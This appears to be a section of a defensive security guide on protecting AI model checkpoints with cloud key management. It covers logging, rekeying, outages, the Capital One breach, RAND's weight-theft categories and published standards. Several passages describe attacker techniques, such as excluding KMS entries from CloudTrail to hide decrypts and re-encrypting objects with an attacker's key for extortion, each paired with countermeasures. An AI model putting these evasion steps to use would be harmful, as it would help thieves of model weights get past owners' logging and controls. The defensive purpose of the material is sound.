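On AWS, the easiest way to hide key use is to exclude KMS entries from a trail, which AWS allows because KMS produces so many of them. The setting excludes all KMS entries or none, and turning it off again doesn't restore what the trail missed. Someone with the cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors permission could exclude the entries for ten minutes, decrypt a data key and restore the setting. The change appears in the log, so it should trigger an immediate alert. According to AWS's *Logging management events*, the setting doesn't affect Event history, where the missing calls remain available for 90 days.

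A safer arrangement is a single trail for the whole organisation that delivers logs to a bucket in a separate logging account. Administrators of the key account can't change the trail or access the bucket. The logging team can use Object Lock to prevent anyone from deleting log files early, and CloudTrail's log file validation to detect altered ones. Someone with control of the whole organisation could still turn off the trail, which is another reason to give very few people that control.

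The logging team will usually encrypt the logs too, and the people whose actions the logs record must not control the key. AWS's *Updating a resource to use your KMS key* warns that disabling the key of an event data store, CloudTrail's searchable archive, stops new entries from arriving and prevents users from searching the old ones. If key-admin controlled that key, it could do both with one call. Reviewers need permission to read the log bucket and to decrypt with the log key, as AWS's *Encrypting CloudTrail log files, digest files, and event data stores* explains, but no permission on the checkpoint keys.

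The developer can turn on Google Cloud's Data Access logs for the whole organisation, and a project's administrators can't turn them off. According to Google Cloud, though, those administrators can exempt particular accounts. If an administrator of the key project exempted eval-reader's service account, that account's decrypts would no longer be logged, while other accounts' decrypts still would be. Adding an exemption changes the project's access policy, and Google always logs such changes, so the developer should set up an alert for every new exemption.

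Azure can send Key Vault log entries to the customer's storage account, where the customer must restrict access and delete old entries. That account should belong to a separate subscription with its own administrators, and its retention rules should prevent early deletion.

A theft may be discovered only when the stolen model appears somewhere, perhaps a year or two later, so the logs should be kept for at least as long as the weights are valuable. At roughly 1.5 KB per entry, the run's saves and restores produce about 12 GB of logs in 60 days, which would cost around $3 a year to store.

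## Rotating, revoking and recovering keys

When the logs show that someone has decrypted a checkpoint without authorisation, an engineer may suggest rotating the key. That would leave the thief's access exactly as it was. People often confuse four operations:

- **Rotating** a KMS key gives it new key material, the secret value with which it encrypts. The KMS keeps the old material, so existing data keys stay readable to everyone the policy allows.
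- **Rewrapping** encrypts existing data keys under a new KMS key. The data keys and the shards don't change.
- **Rekeying** decrypts the shards and encrypts them again with new data keys.
- **Revoking** an identity's right removes it from a policy or ends its grant, so the KMS refuses its later Decrypt calls.

| Operation | Effect on an identity that can still call the KMS | Effect on someone who kept a data key | Time for all 1,440 checkpoints |
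|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating | None | None | Seconds |
| Rewrapping | Locks it out if the new key's policy omits it and someone disables the old KMS key | None | About 20 minutes |
| Rekeying | None, unless the new data keys are under a stricter policy | The kept key can't open the new files, but still opens old copies | About 2.3 days |
| Revoking | Locks it out | None | Seconds to minutes |

Developers rotate KMS keys mostly for compliance. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* explains that a KMS key encrypts only data keys and is almost never used enough to weaken its security, but that contracts or regulations may still require rotation. Automatic rotation happens once a year by default, so a 60-day training run would usually finish before its key rotated. AWS doesn't rotate asymmetric KMS keys, so a developer whose training jobs hold only a public key has to create a new key pair and send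 the new public key to the workers.

Old key material remains after a rotation. AWS keeps the material it generated until the customer deletes the whole KMS key. Google Cloud keeps earlier versions of a key active, but lets the customer disable or destroy individual versions once nothing depends on them.

### What revocation can't take back

When a developer revokes access to a KMS key, the change usually spreads through the service in a few seconds but can take several minutes, according to AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*. If the developer encrypted the exported weights under one data key, a thief needs only one call to KMS in that time to be able to decrypt them all.

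If a thief already has a data key, the developer can't take it back by disabling the KMS key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a virtual machine. If someone disables the KMS key, the machine can still read from and write to the disk, because its hardware already holds the disk's data key. The disk becomes unusable only when someone detaches it and tries to attach it again. An intruder logged in to an evaluation machine could therefore keep reading a checkpoint on its disk.

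A suspected leak of data keys therefore calls for rekeying. Suppose an intruder used eval-server's credentials to decrypt all 4,096 data keys for step 18200. The developer could respond like this:

1. Revoke the role's permission to decrypt and its permission to download.
2. Use the KMS log to list every data key the role obtained.
3. Re-encrypt the affected shards with new data keys, under a KMS key that the role can't use.
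4. Check that the restore identity can open the new files.
5. Delete the old ciphertext, including backups and earlier versions of each object.

The last step, deleting the old copies, is easy to forget. With S3 versioning on, the old version of each shard stays in the bucket, where the stolen key can still decrypt it. If Object Lock protects the old version, the developer can't delete it until the lock expires and has to block access to it in the meantime.

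Rekeying doesn't protect ciphertext that the intruder has already copied along with its key. If the storage logs show that the role downloaded the shards too, the developer should treat that checkpoint as stolen. Rekeying is worthwhile for files that probably haven't left the company but whose keys may have leaked.

After its July 2026 security incident, OpenAI moved the affected family of research checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them.

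### The cost for 20 petabytes

With one data key per shard, the 1,440 checkpoints have about 5.9 million data keys. On AWS, a program can rewrap each one with a ReEncrypt call. At 5,000 calls a second, the job takes just under 20 minutes and costs about $18.

This is so cheap because the program never reads or rewrites the shards. An AWS-encrypted data key takes up less than 200 bytes, so all 5.9 million come to roughly 1 GB. The developer must store the encrypted data keys in files separate from the shards, such as one list per checkpoint. Object stores don't let a program edit part of an object, so if the encrypted key is at the start of the shard's own file, replacing it means rewriting all 3.4 GB. AWS notes that ReEncrypt can't process the formats that the AWS Encryption SDK and S3's client-side encryption library produce, so a developer should find out how to rewrap a library's files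 before encrypting 20 petabytes with it.

Rekeying has to read, decrypt, re-encrypt and write every byte. At 100 GB/s, 20 petabytes take about 2.3 days. At the earlier estimate of 2 GB/s per core, this needs only 100 cores, 50 to decrypt and 50 to encrypt. The network is more demanding, since 100 GB/s would fill eight 100 Gb/s connections in each direction.

The developer can shorten this a lot by choosing what to rekey. The 2 TB of exported weights take 20 seconds at the same speed, and the latest 14 TB checkpoint takes 140 seconds, so those should come first. Most hourly checkpoints have little value after the run, and deleting them takes less time than rekeying them. If the developer keeps only one checkpoint a day, 840 TB remain, which take about 2.3 hours.

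Rekeying also creates a risk, because the program that does it needs permission to decrypt every checkpoint on its list, and an intruder who took over the program could collect them all. The program should run on isolated machines under its own identity and lose its permissions as soon as it finishes. The identity that runs a rewrapping job needs the same precautions, since permission to re-encrypt amounts to permission to decrypt.

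### Which stores can change an object's key in place

A developer who uses client-side encryption chooses where to store the encrypted data keys and can replace them at any time. With server-side encryption, the storage service holds these keys, and the three large cloud providers handle them differently.

Amazon S3 has been able to change an object's key without moving its data since January 2026. The operation, UpdateObjectEncryption, re-encrypts the object's data key under a KMS key that the caller chooses. It usually takes milliseconds, whatever the object's size, according to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*. One batch job can cover up to 20 billion objects, according to AWS's *Update object encryption*. This gives developers an easy way to move old checkpoints from S3's default keys to a KMS key they choose.

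Some of the restrictions affect the arrangements described earlier:

- By default, the new KMS key must belong to the same account as the bucket. A developer who keeps keys in a separate account has to ask AWS Support to allow keys from other accounts in the organisation.
- The operation fails on any object under Object Lock. The developer can lift the lock in the weaker "governance" mode, but not in compliance mode.
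- A request changes only the current version unless the caller names another one, and it doesn't change copies that S3 has replicated to another bucket.
- The caller needs several KMS permissions, including Decrypt, so a write-only training job shouldn't do this work.

**Google Cloud Storage.** An object keeps its original key version for as long as it exists, according to Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation*. To change the key, the developer has to rewrite the object, which creates it again. Google offers batch jobs for this.

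**Azure Storage.** Changing the key affects the whole storage account at once. Microsoft explains that Azure rewraps the account's root encryption key and leaves the data unchanged, so the size of the account doesn't matter. If the developer lets Azure find new key versions automatically, it checks for them only once a day, so Microsoft advises customers to wait 24 hours before disabling the old version.

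### Deleted and disabled keys

Every copy of a checkpoint depends on the same KMS key, including the backups. Losing the key therefore loses all the copies.

AWS makes it hard to delete a key by accident, because a caller can only schedule the deletion, with a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The key stops working at once, but the customer can cancel the deletion until the period ends. After that, the key is gone and nothing encrypted under it can be recovered. The developer should set an alarm for any attempt to use a key that is waiting for deletion, since a failed restore may be the only warning that the key is still needed. A policy condition can also restrict callers' choice of waiting period, for example to the full 30 days.

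Since 2026, AWS has recorded when each key was last used, and a key policy can block the deletion of recently used keys. AWS's sample policy statement blocks both deleting and disabling any key used in the past 365 days. For a checkpoint key, the statement should block only deletion, because on-call staff may have to disable the key to stop a theft.

The condition does not protect an archived model that nobody has opened for over a year. AWS warns that an idle key may still be essential. For archives, the key policy should deny key deletion to everyone except the few identities allowed to retire a model.

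If a retention rule locks an object, Google Cloud doesn't let anyone destroy the key version that encrypts it until the retention period ends. On Azure, a vault that holds a key for a storage account must have purge protection, which stops anyone from permanently removing a deleted key before a recovery period has passed.

### Request limits when a fleet restarts

A KMS limits how many requests a customer can make each second and rejects any over the limit. AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default of 10,000 symmetric operations a second in most regions, and 100,000 in three of the largest. Decrypt, GenerateDataKey and ReEncrypt share this quota.

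When the 500 inference replicas in the running example restart together, they make 250,000 Decrypt calls if each file has its own data key. The time this takes depends on the limit:

| Type of key or service | Calls per second | Time for 250,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric KMS key, largest regions | 100,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Symmetric KMS key, most regions | 10,000 | 25 seconds |
| KMS key in the customer's own hardware or an external store | 1,800 | 2.3 minutes |
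| RSA KMS key | 1,000 | 4.2 minutes |

Downloading the weights takes at least 160 seconds, so the ordinary request limits hardly matter. But a loader that reads through S3 in 64 MB pieces without Bucket Keys would make 15.75 million KMS calls, which would take 26 minutes at 10,000 a second.

Retries can make a restart much slower. If every replica that hits the limit retries immediately, the rejected calls all come back together. Each program should wait a random time before retrying, and wait longer after each failure. Bookman's *Increase quota requested for CryptoRequestsPerMinutePerProject for Terra projects* describes jobs on a research platform that gave up after three attempts when many of them started at once. Their Google Cloud project had a limit of 600 cryptographic requests a minute. At that rate, the fleet's 250,000 calls would take about seven hours.

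AWS counts calls against the account that makes them, even if the key belongs to another account. Running research jobs and inference servers in different accounts therefore keeps the jobs from using up the allowance that the servers need, but moving only the keys to a separate account doesn't. The developer should also leave room for normal work during a rewrapping job, since the 5,000 calls a second in the example use half of the smallest default allowance.

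### Outages in 2025 and 2026

When the KMS is down, inference servers that have already loaded their weights keep working, but servers that need to start and training jobs that need to restart can't get their data keys.

The KMS itself sometimes fails. *Increased Error Rates* (2026), an archived status notice, lists AWS KMS among the services affected by a 71-minute incident on 7 March 2026. A month earlier, Azure customers in the West US region had intermittent failures authenticating to Key Vault or retrieving secrets from it, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

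Even when the KMS is working, a program can't use it to decrypt a checkpoint without proving its identity. On 3 February 2026, a surge of traffic after an earlier outage overwhelmed the service that supplies managed identities in two Azure regions. Microsoft reported that customers had trouble obtaining identity tokens for nearly six hours. If an outage of that length kept the example's training job from restarting, 4,096 idle GPUs would cost about $48,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The October 2025 outage in AWS's Virginia region blocked restarts by disrupting virtual machine launches. AWS reported that a fault in one database service's address records led to launch errors for about 14 hours.

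Whole regions can fail too. In May 2026, customers of Azure's West US 2 region faced failures for about 22 hours. A longer disruption began on 1 March 2026 in AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates. S3 can survive the loss of one availability zone (a group of data centres with its own power), but two zones there were impaired at once. Uploads and downloads failed at high rates, according to AWS's status text, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Two days later, most of the underlying services were still offline, according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026). AWS's neighbouring region in Bahrain had problems at the same time, so a backup there would have been a poor choice. AWS urged customers to move their Middle East workloads elsewhere, according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026).

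The simplest way to protect the training job from a short KMS outage is to fetch the data keys for the next save an hour in advance. Each worker then holds one unused key in memory, which exposes little because the worker already holds the state that the key will encrypt. If the saving code can't get a key because the KMS is unavailable, it must skip the save and never write plaintext, because an unencrypted checkpoint may stay in storage for years. Skipping a save means repeating some training at most.

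To survive the loss of a region, the developer needs both the ciphertext and a usable key somewhere else. The exported weights and the latest checkpoint come to 16 TB, so it isn't necessary to copy all 20 petabytes. There are two common ways to provide the key:

**Multi-Region keys.** AWS can copy a KMS key's material to other regions, and each copy can decrypt what any of the others encrypted. But each copy has its own key policy, so a reader removed from the policy in Oregon may still be able to decrypt in Frankfurt. Disabling one copy also leaves the others working. The policy pipeline and the emergency procedure therefore have to cover every region.

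The checkpoint writer can wrap each data key twice, encrypting it under two unrelated KMS keys and storing both results. Either KMS key can then be used to decrypt the shard. Keeping the second KMS key with another cloud provider also protects the developer if an account is suspended or an administrator deletes the first key. However, an intruder needs to defeat only the weaker of the two policies.

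I'd choose double wrapping for a frontier model's exported weights and final checkpoint, with the second KMS key disabled until someone needs it.

### Extortion with the attacker's own key

Attackers can also use encryption to lock owners out of their own data. In January 2025, the security company Halcyon reported that attackers it called Codefinger had extorted S3 customers by encrypting their files. The attackers didn't exploit any flaw in S3; they had AWS credentials that could read and write the victims' objects. They re-encrypted the objects with their own key using SSE-C, an option in which each request includes a raw key that S3 uses and then discards, and set the files to be deleted within seven days. AWS's logs contained only a fingerprint of the key, which can't be used to decrypt the files.

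The victims' own KMS keys would have offered limited protection. With SSE-KMS, S3 can't rewrite an object for a role that has no permission to decrypt it. But if the checkpoints use client-side encryption, the attacker can encrypt the ciphertext again without being able to read it.

AWS has since moved to restrict the option. In November 2025 it announced that it would deprecate SSE-C because of low usage and security concerns, as Datadog Security Labs noted. AWS planned to turn it off by default from April 2026 for new buckets, and for existing buckets in accounts that had no objects encrypted this way. A developer can also block it explicitly in the bucket policy:

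```
{
  "Sid": "RejectKeysSuppliedByCaller",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:PutObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::heron-ckpt/*",
  "Condition": {"Null": {
    "s3:x-amz-server-side-encryption-customer-algorithm":
      "false"
  }}
}
```

The condition is true when a request includes the header that SSE-C requires, so S3 rejects the upload. Azure still supports keys supplied by the caller, and Datadog found that they are hard to detect because uploads that use them look the same as ordinary uploads in Azure's logs.

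Even with SSE-C blocked, an intruder with enough permissions could use UpdateObjectEncryption to switch millions of shards to another KMS key, without the delay of copying them. By default, the new key must be in the bucket's own account. This helps, but someone who can create a key there can import its key material, switch the objects to that key and then delete the material. AWS has no waiting period for deleting imported material, and only someone with a copy can restore it. The developer should therefore deny s3:UpdateObjectEncryption to every role except the one used for rewrapping, and forbid imported key material unless it's needed. Locked copies of the important checkpoints remain the best defence, since Object Lock prevents anyone from overwriting them or changing their key.

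A saboteur might also schedule the checkpoint key itself for deletion. This stops all new decryption immediately, but the key isn't deleted until after a waiting period of at least a week. An alert on deletion requests gives the developer a chance to cancel during that period and restore access before the loss becomes permanent.

### Destroying a key to retire a model

A developer may want to make a model permanently unreadable, perhaps because it is dangerous or a contract requires its removal. Finding and deleting 5.9 million shards and all their backups is difficult. Destroying the KMS key makes every copy unreadable at once, including forgotten ones, as long as there is no other way to obtain the data keys.

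The developer should start by disabling the key for a few weeks and watching for programs that fail. AWS doesn't record how many ciphertexts a key has produced, so the logs and these failures are the best way to find out what still depends on it. The developer should then schedule the key's deletion with the longest waiting period. CloudTrail records both the scheduling and the deletion, which gives an auditor evidence that the key is gone.

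The method fails in several situations:

- **Someone has plaintext weights or a data key.** A cached file on a research machine is enough, and so is a data key that a reader kept.
- **Another KMS key can open the data.** This may be a replica in another region, the second key in a double-wrapping scheme or a key to which someone rewrapped the files. AWS won't delete a multi-Region primary key until its replicas are gone, but it has no way to know about the other cases.
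- **The key material survives elsewhere.** If the KMS key was in the customer's own AWS CloudHSM hardware cluster, backups of the cluster may still contain it. Deleting the AWS record of a key in an external store doesn't affect the external key at all.
- **An asymmetric key came from imported material.** Anyone who kept the original can create a working replacement. AWS says this isn't possible with symmetric KMS keys, because it binds each ciphertext to one particular KMS key.
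- **The wrapping method breaks.** If someone finds a way to defeat the public-key method that protected the data keys, they no longer need the destroyed private key.

If 30 runs share one KMS key, the developer can't destroy it to retire one run without losing the other 29. They could rewrap the data keys of the runs they want to keep under a new key and then destroy the old one, but the rewrapping takes about 20 minutes of calls for each run of the example's size. Using a separate key from the start is much simpler for a model that may have to be retired on short notice.

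Fine-tuned versions of a model contain most of what the original learned, but their files are usually encrypted under other keys, so the developer has to find and retire those keys too.

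## Testing the arrangement against known thefts and published standards

A key policy can look correct and still let the wrong program open a checkpoint. Someone may have left an old grant in force, or the storage service may decrypt for everyone who can read the bucket. An assessor can find many such faults in an afternoon by trying to break the rules and comparing the results with what the developer expects.

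### Six acceptance tests

The assessor needs a dummy checkpoint that is harmless if it leaks. The training job's role, ckpt-writer, encrypts one full-size shard of random numbers under the real KMS key, with the labels model = heron-1t, run = run-07 and step = test-01. The test uses the real key because a separate test key would have its own policy, which could differ from the one that protects the weights.

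The next day, eval-reader opens the dummy shard. This has to succeed before the other results can be trusted, because a mistyped label or a network fault can also prevent decryption. The assessor then runs the six tests below. Their expected results assume client-side encryption and an organisation-wide rule that only the pipeline can change policies.

| Test | What the assessor tries | Expected result |
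|---|---|---|
| Storage access only | The backup service downloads the shard and asks the KMS to decrypt its data key | The download works, but the KMS returns AccessDenied |
| Yesterday's checkpoint | ckpt-writer asks the KMS to decrypt the data key of the shard it wrote the day before | AccessDenied |
| Key administrator | key-admin calls Decrypt, then tries to replace the key policy and to create a grant | AccessDenied all three times |
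| Policy change | An engineer submits a change to the pipeline with one approval, and later adds a second person's | Nothing changes after one approval. After two, the change takes effect and an alert reaches the security team |
| Copy in another account | An administrator of an unrelated AWS account receives the shard and its encrypted data key, and calls Decrypt | AccessDenied |
| Logging | The assessor compares a written list of all the calls with the logs | Every call appears, with the right role, time and labels |

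For the storage test, the call to the KMS looks like this:

```
aws kms decrypt \
  --profile backup-service \
  --key-id arn:aws:kms:us-west-2:111122223333:key/EXAMPLE \
  --ciphertext-blob fileb://test-shard.key \
  --encryption-context model=heron-1t,run=run-07,step=test-01 \
  --query KeyId --output text
```

If the call unexpectedly succeeds, the last line makes the tool print only the KMS key's identifier, so the plaintext data key doesn't end up on a screen or in a saved terminal session.

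Only AccessDenied counts as a pass. An invalid ciphertext error points to a wrong label or file, so the assessor has to repeat the test.

Two of the tests could damage a working key if the controls are missing. When key-admin tries to replace the key policy, the assessor should submit the current text unchanged, so that a successful call reveals the fault without changing anyone's access. The attempted grant should name a throwaway role and cover only the label step = test-01. For the pipeline test, renaming a statement is enough. The engineer should also try to supply both approvals, using a second account if they have one. The on-call staff shouldn't know about the test in advance, because the assessor also wants to measure their response time.

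The full set of tests makes nine calls to AWS KMS. One is eval-reader's successful Decrypt, and two are the pipeline's policy change and its reversal. The other six are refused, one each from the backup service, ckpt-writer and the outside administrator, and three from key-admin. The developer's logs should contain entries for eight of the nine calls, since AWS records the outside administrator's refusal only in that person's account. The change with a single approval leaves no entry because the pipeline should reject it before calling KMS.

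Other storage designs give different results. With SSE-KMS on S3, the backup service's download itself fails, and the error message lists kms:Decrypt as the missing permission. With server-side encryption on Google Cloud or Azure, the backup service receives a readable file, and editing the key policy cannot prevent this.

The test with another account is easy to misread on S3. When a program copies an object between buckets, S3 decrypts it and encrypts the copy according to the new request or the destination's settings. If eval-reader copies a shard into an outside account's bucket, that account may be able to read the copy without using the developer's key. Under SSE-KMS, the assessor should therefore attempt this copy as eval-reader and expect a network or organisation-wide rule to block it.

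These tests cover only the identities the assessor tried. If 60 roles can read the bucket, a script can repeat the storage test as each of them in a few minutes, and only the approved readers should succeed. The assessor should also read the key policy and list the grants, in case an identity outside those 60 can decrypt. Running all of these checks before each training run and after every policy change would catch most mistakes while they are still easy to undo.

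### How Capital One's encrypted data became readable

In 2019, Paige Thompson, a former engineer on Amazon S3, stole customer data from the American bank Capital One even though the cloud storage was encrypted. The data concerned about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to Capital One (2019), and came mostly from credit card applications.

The FBI agent on the case, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, described how the theft worked:

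1. A misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers and run there. Thompson used a command to obtain credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". WAF normally stands for web application firewall, a filter that protects websites.
2. With those credentials, Thompson listed the names of more than 700 folders or buckets in the bank's cloud storage.
3. A "sync" command then copied the files from those buckets that the role had permission to read.

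Capital One encrypted its data as standard, but stated that "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data". The bank didn't say which keys it used or what the role was allowed to do with them. If S3 managed the keys, permission to read an object was enough to receive it in plaintext. If the bank used a KMS key through S3, the firewall's role must have had permission to decrypt with it. In either case, the stolen credentials let Thompson both read and decrypt the data, so the encryption didn't protect it from her. This is an inference from the two accounts, but the bank's statement is hard to explain otherwise.

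*New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach* quotes a similar complaint from customers who sued over the breach. They alleged that an AWS role automatically decrypts any data it has permission to read, so that "one key unlocks both sets of doors". The claim is accurate for S3's own default keys, but too broad for a customer-managed key, because the owner can leave a role off the list of key users.

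In the same breach, a separate key that the stolen role couldn't use kept most Social Security numbers unreadable. Capital One had replaced some fields, mainly Social Security numbers and account numbers, with substitute values called tokens. Reversing the tokens required a different method and different keys from those used to encrypt the rest of the data, and the bank reported that the tokenised data stayed protected. Thompson therefore had names and addresses in readable form, but only tokens for more than 99 percent of the Social Security numbers. About 140,000 Social Security numbers were still exposed, along with about a million Canadian equivalents.

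A developer could easily repeat Capital One's mistake with checkpoints. Suppose an engineer gives a group of servers one role that can read the bucket and decrypt, because one program in the group evaluates models. A flaw in any other program on those servers would then expose the weights. Most programs near a training cluster have no need to read weights, just as a firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications. Running the storage test as every role in the account, including roles that nobody thinks of as readers, would reveal the problem.

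Capital One's logs contained clear signs of the theft. On 22 March, someone connecting through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, used the role to list the bank's buckets. The role didn't normally do this, according to Martini. Several of the copying commands came from a commercial VPN service. A rule that accepted the role's credentials only from the bank's own network would have blocked those requests, although Thompson might have been able to send them through the misconfigured server instead.

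The bank learned of the theft 117 days later, on 17 July, when a stranger e-mailed to report leaked data. The following year, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, fined Capital One $80 million. The findings in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) cover network security, controls against data loss and the handling of alerts, but not encryption or keys, so a bank reading only the order would not have learned to check who could decrypt its data.

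Thompson scanned millions of addresses for faults like Capital One's, obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and took data from at least 30 of them, according to the appeal court's opinion in *USA v. Thompson* (Justia, 2025). The court noted that Thompson downloaded data where the credentials permitted it, which suggests that narrow permissions protected some of the other organisations. Thompson also used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency and deleted the evidence from their logs.

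### Sorting the ways to steal weights

Capital One lost its data through stolen credentials, but RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories by how the attacker gets in. The effect of a key policy depends more on where the attacker ends up. For example, the same stolen password may lead to a backup server that holds only ciphertext or to an inference server that holds the whole model in memory.

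The table sorts typical examples from each of RAND's categories by what the key policy and the KMS log can do about them. The sorting is not RAND's own, and it assumes client-side encryption, a short list of readers and working logs.

| RAND's category and number of methods | The key policy stops | The KMS log records, at most | Neither has any effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Code on a storage or backup server | Code on an approved reader that calls Decrypt | Code that copies weights from an inference server's memory |
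| Compromising credentials (4) | Use of a backup or write-only role | Use of a reader's role | A login to a machine with decrypted files on its disk |
| Undermining access control (4) | A flaw in the storage service's checks | A flaw that lets an intruder pose as a reader | A flaw in the KMS or the encryption itself |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | A public bucket or forgotten copy of encrypted files | A key policy that admits too many roles | An unencrypted export |
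| Attacks specific to AI (5) | Few or none | Malicious machine learning code that calls Decrypt | Rebuilding a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | A wiretap on encrypted files in transit | Few or none | Signals that leak from a running processor |
| Physical access (7) | Theft of disks or backup tapes | Use of a stolen machine that can still call the KMS | Reading the memory of a running server |
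| Supply chain (3) | A dishonest backup supplier | A tampered reader program that makes extra calls | A tampered reader program that copies weights after a normal load |
| People (5) | A bribed storage administrator | A bribed engineer with permission to decrypt | An engineer who copies weights from a running machine |

A key policy is most useful against thefts from storage, where the attacker gets only ciphertext. It also removes much of the danger from simple mistakes such as leaving a bucket public. Such mistakes are common in any large company, so the protection is worth having even though it can't stop many kinds of theft.

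The middle column contains the thefts that most resemble Capital One's. The intruder or insider has a role that the policy allows to decrypt checkpoints, so the KMS correctly decrypts them. A log entry helps only if someone acts on it. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and if the thief is an engineer who legitimately opens checkpoints every week, even the log may look normal.

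The key policy does not control access to weights in memory, and the 500 inference replicas in the running example may hold 500 plaintext copies of the model for weeks at a time.

Unencrypted exports cause a similar problem in storage. An engineer who decrypts the 2 TB release, converts it to a different file format and saves the result to a shared drive has made a copy that the key policy does not cover. The log contains the original Decrypt call, which an approved person made for a sensible reason, but no entry for the new file or for anyone who later copies it. The developer has to search its storage for files that look like unencrypted weights, starting with the places where engineers convert and compress models.

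A thief can also copy a model without touching its files. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many carefully chosen questions and uses the answers to work out some of its parameters. In distillation, the attacker trains another model to imitate the answers, which produces new weights with some of the same abilities. Both need only an ordinary customer account. The useful defences are to limit what each customer can request and to monitor for suspicious patterns, neither of which involves the KMS. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain in 2024.

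RAND also scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A developer worried mainly about criminals and careless staff can therefore get a lot of protection from the key policy and the six tests, while one that expects an attack by a determined state has to spend much more on the right-hand column.

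### What published standards ask for

Several governments and research groups have published security requirements for model weights. Nearly all call for encryption, but far fewer specify who may decrypt the weights. A developer can meet some of these requirements with an arrangement that would fail the storage test.

RAND's later table of security controls doesn't specify who holds the encryption keys or who may use them. Its main requirement on access is "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." Other entries call for encryption in storage and in transit, role-based access, regular backups, and "hardware-based encryption to secure model weights at rest".

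A Google Cloud bucket with a customer-managed key would arguably meet these requirements, even though the storage service decrypts for every account with read permission. A self-encrypting disk would count as hardware-based encryption, but it protects only against someone who removes the disk. The phrase "authorized personnel" also does not cover the programs that open nearly all checkpoints. An assessor who works only from this table could approve the arrangement that failed at Capital One.

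RAND's 2024 report is broader, with five security levels, one for each class of attacker it defines. RAND placed each security measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it guards against. For access to weights, the report strongly emphasizes interfaces that let programs use a model without copying it, since "most use cases do not require flexible read access to the full weights". This supports limiting use of the decryption key to a short list of users.

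*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in 2024 by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from five countries, recommends encrypting weights at rest and keeping the keys in a hardware security module for use when needed. A cloud KMS with hardware protection fits that description. The guidance separately recommends strict access controls based on roles or attributes, but it doesn't apply them to the keys, so a deployment could follow it even if the KMS checks only the storage service's identity.

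The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, its security measures include:

- encryption of unreleased weights in storage and transport, with at least 256-bit security and with the keys in a trusted platform module, which is a security chip built into a computer
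- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off
- explicit authorisation of the people and software that may access the weights, with an audit at least every six months

Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims, so a central KMS should be acceptable. The rule about memory is stricter than many developers' habits because it forbids saving decrypted weights to a local drive to speed up the next start. The rule on authorisation covers software as well as people, so the EU's code is the closest of these documents to a list of who may use the key. But it regulates access to the weights in general and doesn't specify that the KMS should check each reader.

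The most demanding published document is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the highest of RAND's security levels. It describes defences against operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. It was written for a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to have the option of this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare.

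The draft requires two authorised people for sensitive actions, "with emphasis on operations involving covered models or cryptographic keys protecting them". Covered models are those a company has decided need this level of protection. At least one of the two people must have passed the strictest personnel checks. The draft also suggests enforcing the rule technically, for instance by splitting a secret between two people so that neither can act alone. But each company defines which actions need two people. A company that listed decryption but not changes to the key policy would still let administrators give themselves access.

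Thiergart and colleagues also want keys stored much closer to the model than they are in a cloud KMS. Each AI processor would hold its keys in a dedicated secure element that the host computer can't access, and would run only signed code. The machines with access to weights would sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves", inside a network with no outside connections. A developer that followed the draft would have to run its own key service on that network, because the machines couldn't reach Amazon's or Google's.

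Unlike the other documents, the draft includes a measure to limit the damage after an intruder reaches the plaintext. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would cap the rate at which data can leave. The draft doesn't specify the cap, but at 1 megabit per second the 2 TB of exported weights would take about 185 days to send.

A cap like this works much less well for keys. The data key for a whole release is 32 bytes, which any usable connection can send instantly, and even the 190 MB of data keys for the full training run would get out in about 25 minutes. If encrypted checkpoints exist outside the enclave, a thief could copy them there and smuggle out only the keys. Such copies are likely to exist, because under the draft larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media. The keys for those drives need at least as much protection as the weights inside.

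| Document | Encrypt stored weights? | Where the keys should be | Who may decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's later table of controls | Yes | Not specified | Not specified, apart from limiting access to "authorized personnel" |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Yes | A hardware security module | Not specified, though access to the system needs strict controls |
| The EU code of practice | Yes | A trusted platform module, or an equivalent | Authorised people and software, for legitimate use |
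| Thiergart and colleagues' draft | Yes | A secure element in each AI processor | Signed code in the enclave, with two people for the actions that the company lists |

Developers' commitments have similar gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that employees need a second person's approval to access weights and that permissions expire. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend a RAND security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. Outsiders can learn from these commitments how strongly each company intends to protect its weights, but not which programs may decrypt a checkpoint or who can authorize another program to do so.

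A regulator, customer or board that wants a checkable promise could ask for more specific wording:

> The company keeps a list of every person and program that can cause a checkpoint to be decrypted. Two people approve each change to the list. At least every six months, an independent assessor tries to decrypt a test checkpoint using identities that are not on the list, and reports any attempt that succeeds.

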